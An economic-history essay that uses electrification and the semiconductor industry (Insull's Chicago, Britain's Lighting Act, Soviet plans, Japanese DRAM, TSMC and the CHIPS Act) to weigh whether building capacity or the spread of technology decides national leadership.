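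Countries could also soon get technologies they had not invented. In 1888 Frank Sprague put the first really successful city tram system into operation in Richmond, Virginia, and the German company AEG soon had a licence for it. Yet these countries did not end up roughly level, as they should have done if being first with an invention decided who led.

### Making equipment and using electricity

By 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany, but Germany led in selling equipment, with about half of the world's electrical exports.

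*Monograph of the electrical industry*, a 1927 survey by a German trade association, estimates the value of electrical goods made in different countries in 1913. The United States made 1,400 million marks' worth and Germany 1,300 million. American prices were about 30 per cent higher, so the association cut the American figure to 1,078 million to compare quantities, which put Germany first. The adjustment was rough, and it made the association's own members look better. Even without it, Germany's output was close to that of the United States, which had almost 50 per cent more people.

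*Electric Power*, a 1930 newspaper article, gives figures for electricity use per head. The figures come from different years, but together they show that countries that made more electrical equipment did not always use more electricity per head.

| Country | Electrical goods made in 1913 (million marks, German prices) | The same per person (marks, approximate) | Electricity per head around 1930 (kilowatt-hours a year) |
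|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,300 | 19 | 450 |
| United States | 1,078 | 11 | 813 |
| Britain | 600 | 13 | 330 |
| Canada | 54 | 7 | 1,815 |

In 1913 Germany produced the largest share of electrical equipment, at least at German prices, but the United States used electricity most widely. Which country led therefore depends on whether leadership means production or use. By 1925 the United States led in both, making about twice as much equipment as Germany at German prices. The First World War had set Germany back, but American manufacturers also had a huge number of customers at home, so wide use of electricity may have helped the United States become the largest producer.

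### Chicago, Berlin and London

The historian Thomas Hughes's book *Networks of Power* (1983) compares how Chicago, Berlin and London organised their electricity supply, and the essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* summarises the results. Chicago and Berlin relied on a few large power stations, while London had many small ones. Hughes attributes the difference to the cities' politics, especially how far each local authority's territory and powers extended, and to what their large potential customers wanted. He argues that engineering did not dictate these choices.

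In Chicago, Samuel Insull merged some twenty local companies, installed steam turbines and kept cutting prices to attract households, tramways and factories. Berlin's utility worked closely with the city government. It concentrated on transport and large factories and took less interest in poorer households. London's companies mostly sold lighting at a high profit to hotels, public buildings and wealthy families. Anyone who wanted to supply all of London had to deal with many local authorities, each with a say over its own streets.

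Hughes thinks London's patchwork of electricity systems held back its industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly. But Chicago was a young railway city that was growing fast for other reasons too, and a utility has more reason to build large stations where there are large factories to supply. Industrial growth probably caused some of the electrification.

London had engineers and money, but no one had permission to build on a large scale. Since building capacity includes the ability to get permits, London is an example of weak capacity, although the weakness had little to do with skill at construction.

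### Why a mix of customers makes electricity cheaper

Insull's low prices were good business because of the way a power station's costs work. Electricity is hard to store, so a utility needs enough machinery for the busiest moment of the day, and it has to pay for that machinery even when it stands idle. The cost of each kilowatt-hour is

cost = c + F / h

where c is the cost of fuel per kilowatt-hour, F is the yearly cost of one kilowatt of capacity (mainly interest on the money that paid for it), and h is the number of hours a year for which customers use that capacity in full. A station that serves only evening lighting has a small h.

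As an illustration, suppose fuel costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and a kilowatt of capacity costs $30 a year. Suppose also that lighting customers want one kilowatt for four hours a day and factories want one kilowatt for eight.

| Customers | Hours of full use per day | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting only | 4 | 3.1 cents |
| Factories only | 8 | 2.0 cents |
| Both, at different times | 12 | 1.7 cents |
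| Both, with the lighting hours inside the factory hours | 6 | 2.4 cents |

A utility can use the same generators for factories and lamps if the factories close before the lamps come on, and each group then pays less than it would alone. If both need power at the same time, the utility has to build twice as much capacity and saves nothing by combining them. Utilities therefore looked for customers who used power at different times. They charged less when demand was low and sought chemical works, which ran day and night. Trams were also valuable because they used a lot of power during the day.

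Engineers called this "building load". Lower prices attracted more customers, which justified larger and more efficient generators, which lowered prices again. London's lighting companies were stuck near the top row of the table. Their electricity was so expensive that only people who could afford a luxury bought it, and they all wanted it in the evening.

A country with a good mix of customers gets more electricity out of each power station, so it needs fewer stations to produce the same amount. Some of America's lead in electricity per head may therefore have come from finding more uses for its stations, even if Americans were no better at building them.

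### Britain raises a fortune and wastes it

Electrification in Britain started fairly well. Kennedy and Delargy found in stock exchange records that 39 British electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in 1882 alone, while Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886.

Almost half of the British money went to Anglo-American Brush and 16 companies that had bought rights to use its equipment. Anglo-American Brush owned the rights to Charles Brush's lighting system outside North America. In August 1882 its directors used the cash from selling rights to the 16 companies to pay a special dividend, and gave themselves bonuses. In December they revealed bank loans and called on shareholders for more money to repay them. The shares collapsed. By the end of 1885 all but one of the 16 companies had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth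 of their cash.

Competent engineers suffered too. Robert Hammond had set up small public electricity supplies in three towns on the south coast and had switched from Brush's generators to better ones by Sebastian de Ferranti, but nobody would lend to him and he wound up his company in 1885. Other failed companies sold off their equipment cheaply, which hurt the remaining manufacturers. Britain was also unlucky that William Siemens died suddenly in November 1883. His brother Werner moved the family's work on electric power to Berlin, leaving the London firm to concentrate on undersea telegraph cables.

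Before the crash, British equipment makers had raised £1.59 million and supply companies £1.24 million. Among companies launched from 1883 to 1888, equipment makers raised only £459,000 and supply companies £1.12 million. Kennedy and Delargy think this imbalance did lasting harm. In the United States and Germany, equipment makers competed to find new uses for electricity, which helped lower its cost. In Britain, the supply companies put together their own systems from whatever they could find. These systems were reliable but expensive, and offered little besides light.

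The crash explains why so little money went into electricity at first, but the change in the law on electricity supply better explains why new supply companies later raised more than new equipment makers. From 1883 to 1886, the two groups raised similar amounts, about £126,000 and £120,000 respectively. About four fifths of the gap between them opened in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to relax the law, and almost all the rest opened in 1888, when Parliament did so.

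It is also unclear how much Anglo-American Brush would have achieved had it kept its money. Its standard generator powered too few lamps to be cheap, and the indoor lamp it bought the rights to was much worse than Swan's or Edison's. Better access to capital would not have saved Woodhouse and Rawson, a later equipment maker. It had raised £533,000 in cash by 1892, well over Edison's early total, but went into liquidation the next year after losing money on a lighting scheme in Paris, sales offices in the colonies and badly managed contracts at home.

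Britain still ended up with an electrical industry. By 1913 it made slightly more electrical equipment per person than the United States, according to the German trade association's figures. But two of the main producers were subsidiaries of the American firms Thomson-Houston and Westinghouse. Britain had become a place where foreign firms made products they had developed elsewhere. Dan Wang fears a similar outcome for countries that lose their engineering base, although in Britain manufacturing returned before the development of new technology did.

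### How much blame the Lighting Act deserves

Many historians blame the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 for Britain's slow start. Parliament wanted to prevent monopolies like those of the gas companies, so it expected local authorities to supply electricity themselves. If they did not, a private company could apply to do so, but after 21 years the local authority could buy it out, paying only the second-hand value of its equipment and nothing for the business it had built up.

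These terms were off-putting, and by 1884 nobody was supplying electricity under the Act. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years and made it harder for local authorities to obstruct companies. A wave of new supply companies followed, many of which had been waiting for the change.

Kennedy and Delargy accept that the Act did harm but think historians have exaggerated it. The local authorities' power came from their control of the streets, so a company could avoid the Act by running its wires over the rooftops. In Liverpool two engineers did this from 1883 and built a thriving business, which the city bought for £405,000 in 1896. Of the 17 private companies that local authorities had taken over by 1914, only one was forced to sell. On average, investors in these companies earned 11.1 per cent a year.

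Those returns are weaker evidence than they look. At least 12 of the 17 companies started after Parliament had relaxed the Act, so their returns do not show what investors would have earned under the original terms. The four that certainly started earlier earned between 2.7 and 12.4 per cent, but they were the ones willing to start without permission. An investor in 1883 also could not have known that local authorities would later pay generously.

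The failure of Edison's station at Holborn Viaduct is a better argument in the Act's defence. Edison blamed the Act, but *Networks of Power?* (Gooday and Harrison Moore, 2021) points out that Holborn's customers preferred gas even when his company sold electricity at a loss to match the price of gas. After four years the company gave up and the area went back to gas lighting. Britain already had a good gas network, and gas companies soon won poorer customers as well by installing coin meters. The number of gas customers tripled between 1890 and 1914. Good existing infrastructure can therefore slow the building of its replacement.

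The effects of the Act and the crash are hard to separate by timing, because Parliament passed the Act in the same month that Anglo-American Brush paid its disastrous dividend. Most likely, the Act delayed public supply by several years, while the crash and poor management hurt equipment makers more than the Act did. But the Act hurt equipment makers too, because they would have had more customers without it.

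Local control of electricity supply persisted in Britain. Liverpool's supply stopped at the city boundary, so it could not use alternating current to serve a wider area cheaply. In 1889 an official committee restricted Ferranti's plan to supply much of London from one very large station. Newcastle was the main exception. Its supply company had gifted engineers with family ties to powerful industrialists and local politicians who wanted cheap power for factories.

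### What the national grid changed

Britain had failed to organise its electricity supply for more than forty years, and the First World War exposed how far it had fallen behind. In 1926 Parliament set up a national board to connect the best power stations with high-voltage lines, and most of this national grid was working by the mid-1930s. British engineers had learned a good deal by then, but the decisive change was that one body had the authority to build.

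Even with the grid, British manufacturers paid about 50 per cent more for electricity than American ones in 1935, according to Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*. They attribute the difference mainly to America's cheap coal and oil. If they are right, better organisation could have made British electricity cheaper but probably not as cheap as American electricity.

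They also compared how much electricity factories used per worker in five countries. For most of the interwar period, American factories used about three times as much as European ones. The European countries followed roughly the same path, reaching the American level of 1907 in the early 1920s and the American level of 1920 by the mid-1930s. This weakens the argument that London's failings explain Britain's industrial performance. Germany had Berlin's well-run utility and the world's leading exporters of equipment, yet its factories do not seem to have used much more electricity per worker than Britain's.

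Similar use of electricity also brought different results. In France, manufacturing productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and then stagnated, whereas Britain's began improving in the 1920s, before the grid existed, and kept improving in the 1930s. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22. This period was short and began in a slump, and the benefits of new motors may take longer to appear. Still, one would expect a weak correlation if installing motors does little until firms redesign their factories around them.

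### Countries with waterfalls

Canada, Norway and Switzerland could produce electricity cheaply because they had mountains, rivers and small populations. They did not overtake the United States as technological leaders, which suggests that a plentiful supply of electricity is not enough to make a country one.

By about 1930, Canada used more than twice as much electricity per head as the United States, but it did not become more productive than the United States and was never the main source of new electrical technology. Much of its power went to energy-intensive industries such as paper and aluminium, and one smelter can use as much as many ordinary workshops. High consumption may therefore show only that a few industries have moved to where power is cheap.

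Norway was similar. It had fertiliser and metal plants beside its waterfalls, and Norwegians had invented one of the main processes for making fertiliser with electricity, but the country made only about 10 million marks' worth of electrical equipment in 1913, or 4 marks per person. Switzerland made 45 million, or about 12 marks per person, close to the American level, and Swiss firms designed some of the most advanced generators in Europe. Both countries had plenty of hydropower, so hydropower can't explain why only Switzerland became an important maker of equipment. A likely reason is Switzerland's older engineering industry. That explanation would fit both Ding's argument and Wang's, since the industry had trained engineers and given them factories to work in.

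These countries are a better test of the value of cheap electricity than of building capacity, because their waterfalls came from geography and Norway relied heavily on foreign investors to develop its own. They were also too small to lead the world in total production, however much they built. Productivity per person is a fairer measure, and cheap electricity did not put them ahead on it.

### Soviet electrification

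The Soviet Union was large enough to become a leading power and made electrification a national priority. Before the revolution, Russia had electrified slowly. Coopersmith (1992), in *The Electrification of Russia, 1880-1926*, blames the country's small cities, limited industry, shortage of finance and technical support, and overbearing state administration. Russian engineers kept up with foreign science, and foreign firms supplied much of the capital and equipment, but new technology spread slowly. Coopersmith thinks Hughes pays too much attention to invention and too little to how countries acquire technology from abroad and spread it. On the eve of the revolution, factories that had electric motors still mostly used them to drive machines in groups, according to a translated Soviet account released by the CIA.

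In February 1920 the new Soviet government set up a commission to plan a network of regional power stations. Its report ran to more than 500 pages. Von Geldern's *Electrification of the Countryside* describes it as the first attempt at a single plan for the whole economy. The engineer in charge, Gleb Krzhizhanovskii, presented the plan in Moscow with a map on which light bulbs marked the future stations. Moscow had so little power that lighting the map blacked out some of the city's districts.

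Soviet electrification was slow at first. The Soviet Union produced 4.1 billion kilowatt-hours in 1926–27, according to the Soviet Union Information Bureau, or about 28 per person. American utilities produced 88 billion in 1928, more than 700 per person. The Soviet government then built much faster, partly with American help. American engineers advised on its dam on the Dnieper, and General Electric supplied the first generators. By 1940, annual output was about 48 billion kilowatt-hours according to official statistics, more than ten times the 1926–27 figure.

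Soviet leaders could finance and approve huge projects without persuading investors or local councils, yet Ding's account of the later decades shows that Soviet industry remained poor at adopting new methods. This is fairly strong evidence that building capacity is not sufficient for high productivity. Central planners gave factory managers little reason to care whether new equipment made their factories more efficient, and more power stations would not have fixed that. This weakens a reply that supporters of building capacity could make, which is that the Soviet Union had not finished building because it never generated as much electricity per person as the United States.

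### One statistic, two theories

Electricity per head is hard to interpret because it measures building and diffusion at the same time. It equals

(capacity per head) × (hours of full use a year)

Capacity per head mostly reflects what a country has built, while the hours that capacity is used reflect how well the country has found uses for it. Capacity also depends partly on demand, since utilities usually build power stations only when they expect to have customers for them.

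In 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany, which makes Ding's assumption that advanced countries all had the basic infrastructure look doubtful. Someone who believes that the capacity to build decides who leads could take this as evidence that America's advantage was physical. Ding could just as easily say that Americans had spread electricity through more of their economy. The figure is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

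American manufacturers used far more electricity and paid less for it. Stronger demand alone should have raised the price, at least for a while, so supply must have been part of the explanation. But a wide mix of customers also makes electricity cheaper to supply, as Insull understood, and so does cheap coal. A low price could therefore result from good building, successful diffusion or geography.

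Adoption among people who already have access to a power line, such as the share of workshops on a street that buy motors, is a better measure of diffusion than the total output of the local power station. National statistics from this period rarely provide it. *An Electrical Nation*, a newspaper report of official American estimates, puts the share of Americans living in homes with electric wiring at 62 per cent at the end of 1928. The figure does not distinguish people whom the lines had not reached from people who could not afford to connect.

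### American factories were already ahead

Electrification, by any measure, came too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry estimates that the average American manufacturing worker already produced about twice as much as the average British one around 1870, before either country had a public electricity supply. Even in 1900, American factories got very little of their power from electric motors.

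American manufacturing productivity did not grow faster when the first electric motors arrived. Output per worker grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1879 to 1889, when factories used electricity almost only for light. Growth slowed to 0.85 per cent a year from 1889 to 1900, then rose to 1.89 per cent from 1900 to 1913, according to Ristuccia and Solomou, who think the later recovery was mostly a normal upswing.

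Electricity probably widened the American lead during the surge of the 1920s. This supports the weakest version of the building thesis, in which infrastructure helps a country that is already doing well. But the United States had gained its lead with steam engines, water wheels and, if Ding is right, machine tools. If building infrastructure helped it overtake Britain, the railways are the more likely cause, since they gave American factories a national market before most of those factories had an electric motor.

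## National histories of the semiconductor industry

Semiconductors are a better test of the rival theories than electricity, because the lead in making them passed from one country to another. American firms invented the transistor and the integrated circuit and dominated chip-making until the late 1970s. Japanese firms then took over the market for memory chips, and by the mid-1980s Japan sold more chips overall than the United States. American firms recovered in the 1990s, mostly with chips whose value lay in their design. Since then, many of them have stopped making chips and send their designs to factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

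### American invention and its first customers

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, developed the first transistor in 1947. AT&T licensed it for a nominal fee to firms of any nationality, and Bell Labs ran seminars on how to make it, as Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) recount in *Strategy and Circumstance*. Despite this foreign access, the United States stayed ahead for three decades.

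One reason was that American engineers kept changing jobs. William Shockley left Bell Labs to start his own company near San Francisco, and in 1957 eight of his staff left to set up a semiconductor division for Fairchild, a camera company. One of them, Jean Hoerni, developed a way to make transistors in large batches. Another, Robert Noyce, extended the method to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

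Another reason was that the American government bought chips when nobody else would. In 1962 it bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States, $4 million worth, for missiles and spacecraft. It also insisted on a second supplier for each chip, which spread the know-how. By 1978 the market had grown to $2.1 billion and the government's share had fallen to 10 per cent.

By 1975, only one of the big electronics companies that had made vacuum tubes, RCA, was still among the ten largest American chip makers. These companies had factories and money, but chips were a small part of their business and got little of their managers' attention. In this early period, the American lead owed more to inventors and customers than to any special ability to build.

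### How experience lowers the cost of a chip

A factory makes chips in batches on thin slices of silicon called wafers, and many of the chips don't work. Early in the life of a new chip, as much as 90 per cent of the output may be faulty. With practice the share can fall below 10 per cent, so each working chip costs much less. Economists call this learning by doing, and usually describe it with the formula

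unit cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is the total number of chips made so far, a is the cost of the first one and b measures how fast costs fall. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32 and each doubling of Q cuts the unit cost by a fifth. Making eight times as many chips means three doublings, so the unit cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent of what it was.

If all this learning stayed inside the firm, whoever started first could keep undercutting everyone else. If it stayed inside the country, a government could help its whole industry by subsidising one factory. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested both ideas on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. They had quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip. They defined a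 firm's experience as

E = own output + α × (domestic rivals' output) + γ × (foreign rivals' output)

The learning rate averaged about 20 per cent. On average, α was 0.28 and γ was 0.32, so a firm learned over three times as much when it made a chip itself as when a rival made one, and the rival's location made little difference.

Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips, and its domestic and foreign rivals have made 20 million each. Its experience is equivalent to making 22 million chips. If it makes another 10 million, its unit cost falls by 11 per cent. If foreign rivals make them instead, its unit cost falls by 4 per cent. A newcomer from a third country would start with experience equivalent to making 16 million chips, and by this formula its costs would be only about 11 per cent above the established firm's. That is probably too optimistic, because a newcomer may not be able to use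 what others have learned, and it still has to pay for a factory.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of how rivals choose their output. Their estimates depend on that model. They also found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped with the next in only two cases out of seven, and then only slightly. If so, a lead in memory chips was never very secure, because firms had to build up much of their experience again with each new generation, about every three years.

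Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Like Irwin and Klenow, he finds that firms learn mainly from their own output and that a rival's nationality matters little. But he also finds that learning carried over widely between generations of chips, and he sees some signs that Japanese firms learned faster. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others in DRAM, the chip at the centre of the Japanese challenge.

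### Japan's rise in memory chips

Japanese chip makers started out making chips for calculators, which used nearly half of all the integrated circuits sold in Japan in the early 1970s. Portable calculators needed chips that used little power, so Japanese firms chose CMOS circuits. American firms preferred NMOS, which was cheaper at first. By 1983–84 CMOS was cheaper as well as more efficient, and much of the Americans' experience with NMOS was obsolete. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that Japan's customers had pushed its firms towards the better technology before anyone knew it was better.

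The change of leadership is clearest in DRAM. The market shares below come from Langlois and Steinmueller, and the dates from Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996).

| DRAM generation | Year introduced | Highest American share (%) | Highest Japanese share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95 | 5 |
| 4K | 1973 | 83 | 17 |
| 16K | 1976 | 59 | 41 |
| 64K | 1979 | 29 | 71 |
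| 256K | 1982 | 8 | 92 |
| 1M | 1985 | 4 | 96 |
| 4M | 1989 | 2 | 98 |

These figures cover only chips that firms sold to others. IBM made chips for its own computers, and in the mid-1980s it was probably the largest semiconductor producer in the world, making nearly 25 per cent more than Japan's NEC. The United States could therefore still make memory chips after it had lost the market for them.

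Japan's share of all chip sales rose more slowly. According to the Cato Institute, the market share of American firms that sold chips to others fell from 60 per cent in 1975 to just under 50 per cent in 1985, while the Japanese share doubled from 20 to 40 per cent.

Money was a large part of the Japanese advantage. Most American chip makers were independent companies with thin profits, so they cut investment in every recession and ran short of capacity when demand recovered. One recession delayed their 16K chips. Japanese chip makers belonged to large electronics groups that could finance a new factory from other businesses. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, adds that many had ties to a large bank, which probably helped them survive the bad years.

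Japanese firms also took fewer engineering risks. For the 64K generation of memory chips, they enlarged a design that already worked, while American firms ran into trouble trying new designs and new manufacturing processes at the same time. In the early 1980s, defects were probably two to ten times as common in American memory chips as in Japanese ones.

Historians disagree more about joint research. The state-owned telephone company NTT gave Japanese firms its designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips, and one account that Irwin and Klenow quote says Japan could not have caught up so quickly without them. Irwin thinks admirers of Japanese industrial policy have "wholly exaggerated" the trade ministry's role. Irwin and Klenow's results give him some support, because in those two generations Japanese firms do not seem to have learned noticeably more from one another than from foreign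 firms. However, their method measures what firms learned from production, so it would miss most of the benefit of receiving a good design beforehand.

This episode fits the building thesis quite well. Japan overtook the United States, which had invented the chip, by investing steadily and making chips carefully.

### Why American firms recovered

In 1985 demand for memory chips collapsed, and the market shrank by 60 per cent. Every American firm that sold DRAM left the market except Texas Instruments and Micron. Many people in the industry thought this would ruin American manufacturing, because they regarded DRAM as the "technology driver", the product on which firms learned to make everything else. Pisano and Shih later reasoned in much the same way about the industrial commons.

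The American chip industry was not ruined. Firms such as Intel improved their manufacturing by making processors and other kinds of chip, and concentrated on chips whose buyers cared more about design than price. By 1996 American companies made 72 per cent of the world's microprocessors and related chips, and Japanese companies made 21 per cent. Intel made 43 per cent. Its revenue in 1998 was $22.7 billion, more than that of the next three chip makers combined.

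Some of this was luck, since Intel did not foresee that losing the memory market would leave it in a better business. Demand for processors grew as personal computers spread quickly, particularly in the United States. Computers used 40 per cent of the integrated circuits on the open market in 1989 and 50 per cent in 1996, while the share going to consumer goods and cars, which suited Japanese firms better, fell from 28 to 23 per cent. This is the mechanism in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, in which wide use of a technology rewards the people who improve it. It also gives Ding's theory some support, since the spread of computers in the United States helped American firms regain the lead in chips.

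Better manufacturing also helped American firms recover. Langlois and Steinmueller cite a government study which found that American yields, the share of chips that work, rose from 60 per cent in 1986 to 84 per cent in 1991, while Japanese yields rose from 75 to 93 per cent. If a wafer with 100 chips cost $600 to process, each working chip would have cost American firms $10.00 and Japanese firms $8.00 in 1986, and $7.14 and $6.45 in 1991. Japan's cost advantage from yields would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent. American firms recovered while they were still worse at making chips, which is hard to explain if skill in manufacturing decides who leads.

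Many people credited the American chip industry's recovery to the 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan. Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips too cheaply abroad and, in a secret letter, acknowledged American hopes that foreign firms would get slightly over 20 per cent of the Japanese market. Irwin, who then worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the agreement had little to do with the recovery. Japan's trade ministry pressed firms to produce less, which raised prices. Japanese firms reportedly made $1.2 billion on one-megabit memory chips in 1988, and no American firm returned to DRAM. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, Baldwin (1994) judges that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because it did not apply inside Japan, where computer makers could still buy cheap memory.

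Baldwin also criticises the price floor for ignoring the learning curve. When each chip a firm makes lowers the cost of later ones, selling the first batches below cost can be a sensible investment rather than an attempt to drive rivals out of business.

The agreement had some successes. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992, which Irwin attributes partly to pressure from the trade ministry. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But Micron was a small company, and neither result explains Intel's success.

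SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, is a more plausible cause of the industry's recovery. The federal government matched its members' contributions. Congress renewed the funding in 1993, and in 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on federal money by 1997 (Irwin and Klenow 1996). *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that federal intervention rescued the industry. The timing is consistent with this, since American yields improved in the consortium's early years. But American firms were also copying Japanese quality control independently, so SEMATECH cannot account for all of the improvement. And if most of the recovery came from design, a programme to improve manufacturing can only have been a secondary cause.

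South Korean competition explains Japan's decline better than it explains America's recovery. Samsung had become the largest maker of DRAM by the mid-1990s, and the high prices that followed the 1986 agreement had sped up Korean firms' entry into the market. In 1996 the three big Korean firms had about 36 per cent of DRAM sales and the five largest Japanese firms still had about 44 per cent, but the market had shrunk from $40.8 billion to $25.1 billion in a year. Korean firms took customers from Japanese firms, but this could not by itself raise the American share of all chip sales.

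The main cause was therefore the shift from memory to processors and other design-intensive chips. The industry's structure made that shift easier because its many small firms could try many designs at once. A study summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu* concludes that this fragmentation, which a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had criticised in 1989, helped the recovery. More new American chip companies started in the mid-1980s, the industry's worst years, than in any earlier period.

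### Japan's productivity after its chip lead

Japan's economic growth fell sharply in the 1990s, although leading-sector theory predicted that its success in chips and consumer electronics would lift its whole economy above its rivals. Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, attribute the slump to slow productivity growth. They estimate that total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991 and by 0.2 per cent a year for the rest of the 1990s.

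The size of this fall depends heavily on the method. Fukao, Inui and colleagues (2004), in *Sectoral Productivity and Economic Growth in Japan, 1970–98*, made their own estimates from data on 84 sectors, adjusting for changes in workers' age and education. They then adjusted for idle factories too.

| Estimate of Japan's total factor productivity growth | 1983–91 (% a year) | From 1991 (% a year) | Fall (percentage points) |
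|---|---|---|---|
| Hayashi and Prescott | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Fukao and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Fukao and colleagues, allowing for idle capacity | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Fukao and colleagues' approach seems better, because a factory that stands half empty in a recession can still produce as well as it did before. In their accounts, Japan's annual economic growth slowed by 2.7 percentage points, and productivity explains only about a sixth of that. The rest came from a working-age population that had almost stopped growing, shorter hours, less investment and slower improvement in workers' skills, none of which has much to do with chips.

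Japan's share and property prices also crashed at the start of the 1990s, leaving its banks with bad loans. Hayashi and Prescott doubt that this explains the slump, because firms of all sizes could still find money to invest. Some other economists think weak demand was the main problem. Others think banks did damage by keeping inefficient firms alive, in which case the crash could have lowered productivity even if good firms had no trouble borrowing.

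*Productivity in Japan, the US, and the Major EU Economies* (Fukao and Miyagawa, 2007) compares six countries after 1995. Japan still had the fastest productivity growth in the sector that includes electrical machinery and communications. Its largest declines were in distribution (shops, wholesalers and transport) and in the rest of manufacturing. These two sectors employed about 40 per cent of Japan's labour, and American firms were putting computers to use in both. Japanese factories were about as productive as American ones, but Japanese services were far less productive than American services.

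This is the pattern Ding's theory would predict, although the evidence on computers is mixed. Fukao and Miyagawa find that investment in information technology contributed less to Japanese growth after 1995 than before, in every sector. An earlier study they both worked on had found a rapid increase in the late 1990s, and faster productivity growth in several service industries during the decade. The later study probably deserves more weight because it used a newer database that made countries easier to compare. The link between computers and productivity is a correlation across six countries, and Fukao and Miyagawa offer it as only part of the explanation.

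The comparison with Europe gives reason to doubt that Japan's industrial strategy caused its productivity slowdown. Productivity growth in Germany, France, Britain and Italy slowed by a similar amount after 1995, though none of them had centred its industrial strategy on memory chips. The United States was the exception. Productivity growth in Japan's market sector also recovered, to 1.3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Japan's chip makers were still losing ground during those years.

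Japan's lead in chip production was clearly not enough to make its whole economy highly productive. Betts ranks it 16th among twenty rich countries in output per working-age person in 1990, when its firms made nearly all the newest memory chips on the market. It is much less certain whether Japan would have done better by making fewer chips and using more computers, because ageing and the financial crash would have slowed its economy anyway.

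### When manufacturing is the frontier

A supporter of the building thesis could answer that memory chips were the wrong product to judge by. DRAM was a standard good that several countries learned to make, but today only a handful of firms can make the most advanced processors, and manufacturing those processors is itself frontier technology.

TSMC opened in Taiwan in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. The Taiwanese government put up almost half the money, and the Dutch company Philips contributed technology. Better design software and more standardised manufacturing had made it practical for one company to design a chip and another to make it. Small American firms could therefore sell chips without paying for a factory, and TSMC received their orders. According to the learning-curve argument, a factory that serves many designers gains experience faster than one that serves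 only its owner.

TSMC was behind Intel for most of its history, but moved ahead around 2018, after Intel had struggled for years with a new manufacturing process. Intel had money, experienced engineers and the best-selling processors in the world, but still could not make the chips on time. It later began having TSMC make some of its processors. This is good evidence for Dan Wang's view that process knowledge is hard to buy. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* also supports this view, finding that yields improve through deliberate effort and that some of the knowledge is lost when a firm moves a new process elsewhere.

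The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. A laser produces the light by vaporising tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and very precise mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and a group of American chip makers led by Intel helped to pay for it. ASML then spent about two decades making the technology work in a factory. Nikon and Canon of Japan, once the leading makers of machines for printing chip patterns, never brought a competing extreme ultraviolet machine to market.

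American invention did not lead to American production of lithography machines, and the Netherlands, which learned to make them, now controls the supply. But ASML's success is weak evidence about a nation's capacity to build. Its mirrors come from Germany, and its light sources come from a California company it bought. ASML's skill is in combining other firms' work, which is a different ability from finishing power stations quickly.

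Industry statistics show the split between design and fabrication. American companies have had roughly half of the world's chip sales since the late 1990s, but by industry estimates the share of manufacturing capacity in the United States fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022. That year Taiwan had roughly 70 per cent of the capacity for the most advanced processors, and South Korea had almost all the rest. By mid-2025 TSMC was receiving about 70 per cent of what designers paid contract manufacturers.

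Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that America's lead in AI chips also depends on foreign equipment and materials, some of which come from a single supplier. The lead would be worth much less if Taiwan's factories stopped production. Advanced fabrication therefore seems necessary for leadership in AI chips, but a country can buy it abroad, at least in peacetime.

Taiwan's position also shows the limits of what fabrication brings, since the most capable AI models come from elsewhere.

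### What American factory subsidies have built

The United States has tried to bring fabrication back through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for factories, along with a tax credit for building and equipping them. The act is close to a direct test of whether a rich country can buy back lost manufacturing capacity.

TSMC's factory in Arizona has the best results so far. The company planned to begin production in 2024, then postponed it to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. It ultimately began volume production in late 2024. That autumn, a TSMC executive said early yields were slightly better than in comparable Taiwanese factories. In October 2025 the factory produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips.

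TSMC's Arizona factory shows that a firm can move its process knowledge abroad if it sends enough of its own people, but not that Americans have acquired that knowledge independently. The factory was also using an older process than TSMC's newest factories in Taiwan, and its Blackwell chips still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory.

Intel's record is worse. It began making chips with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025, but it has delayed the opening of its large site in Ohio from 2025 to 2030 or later. Its main difficulty in Ohio was having too few outside customers to justify another factory, rather than construction. In August 2025 the federal government took about a tenth of the company in exchange for Intel's remaining subsidies.

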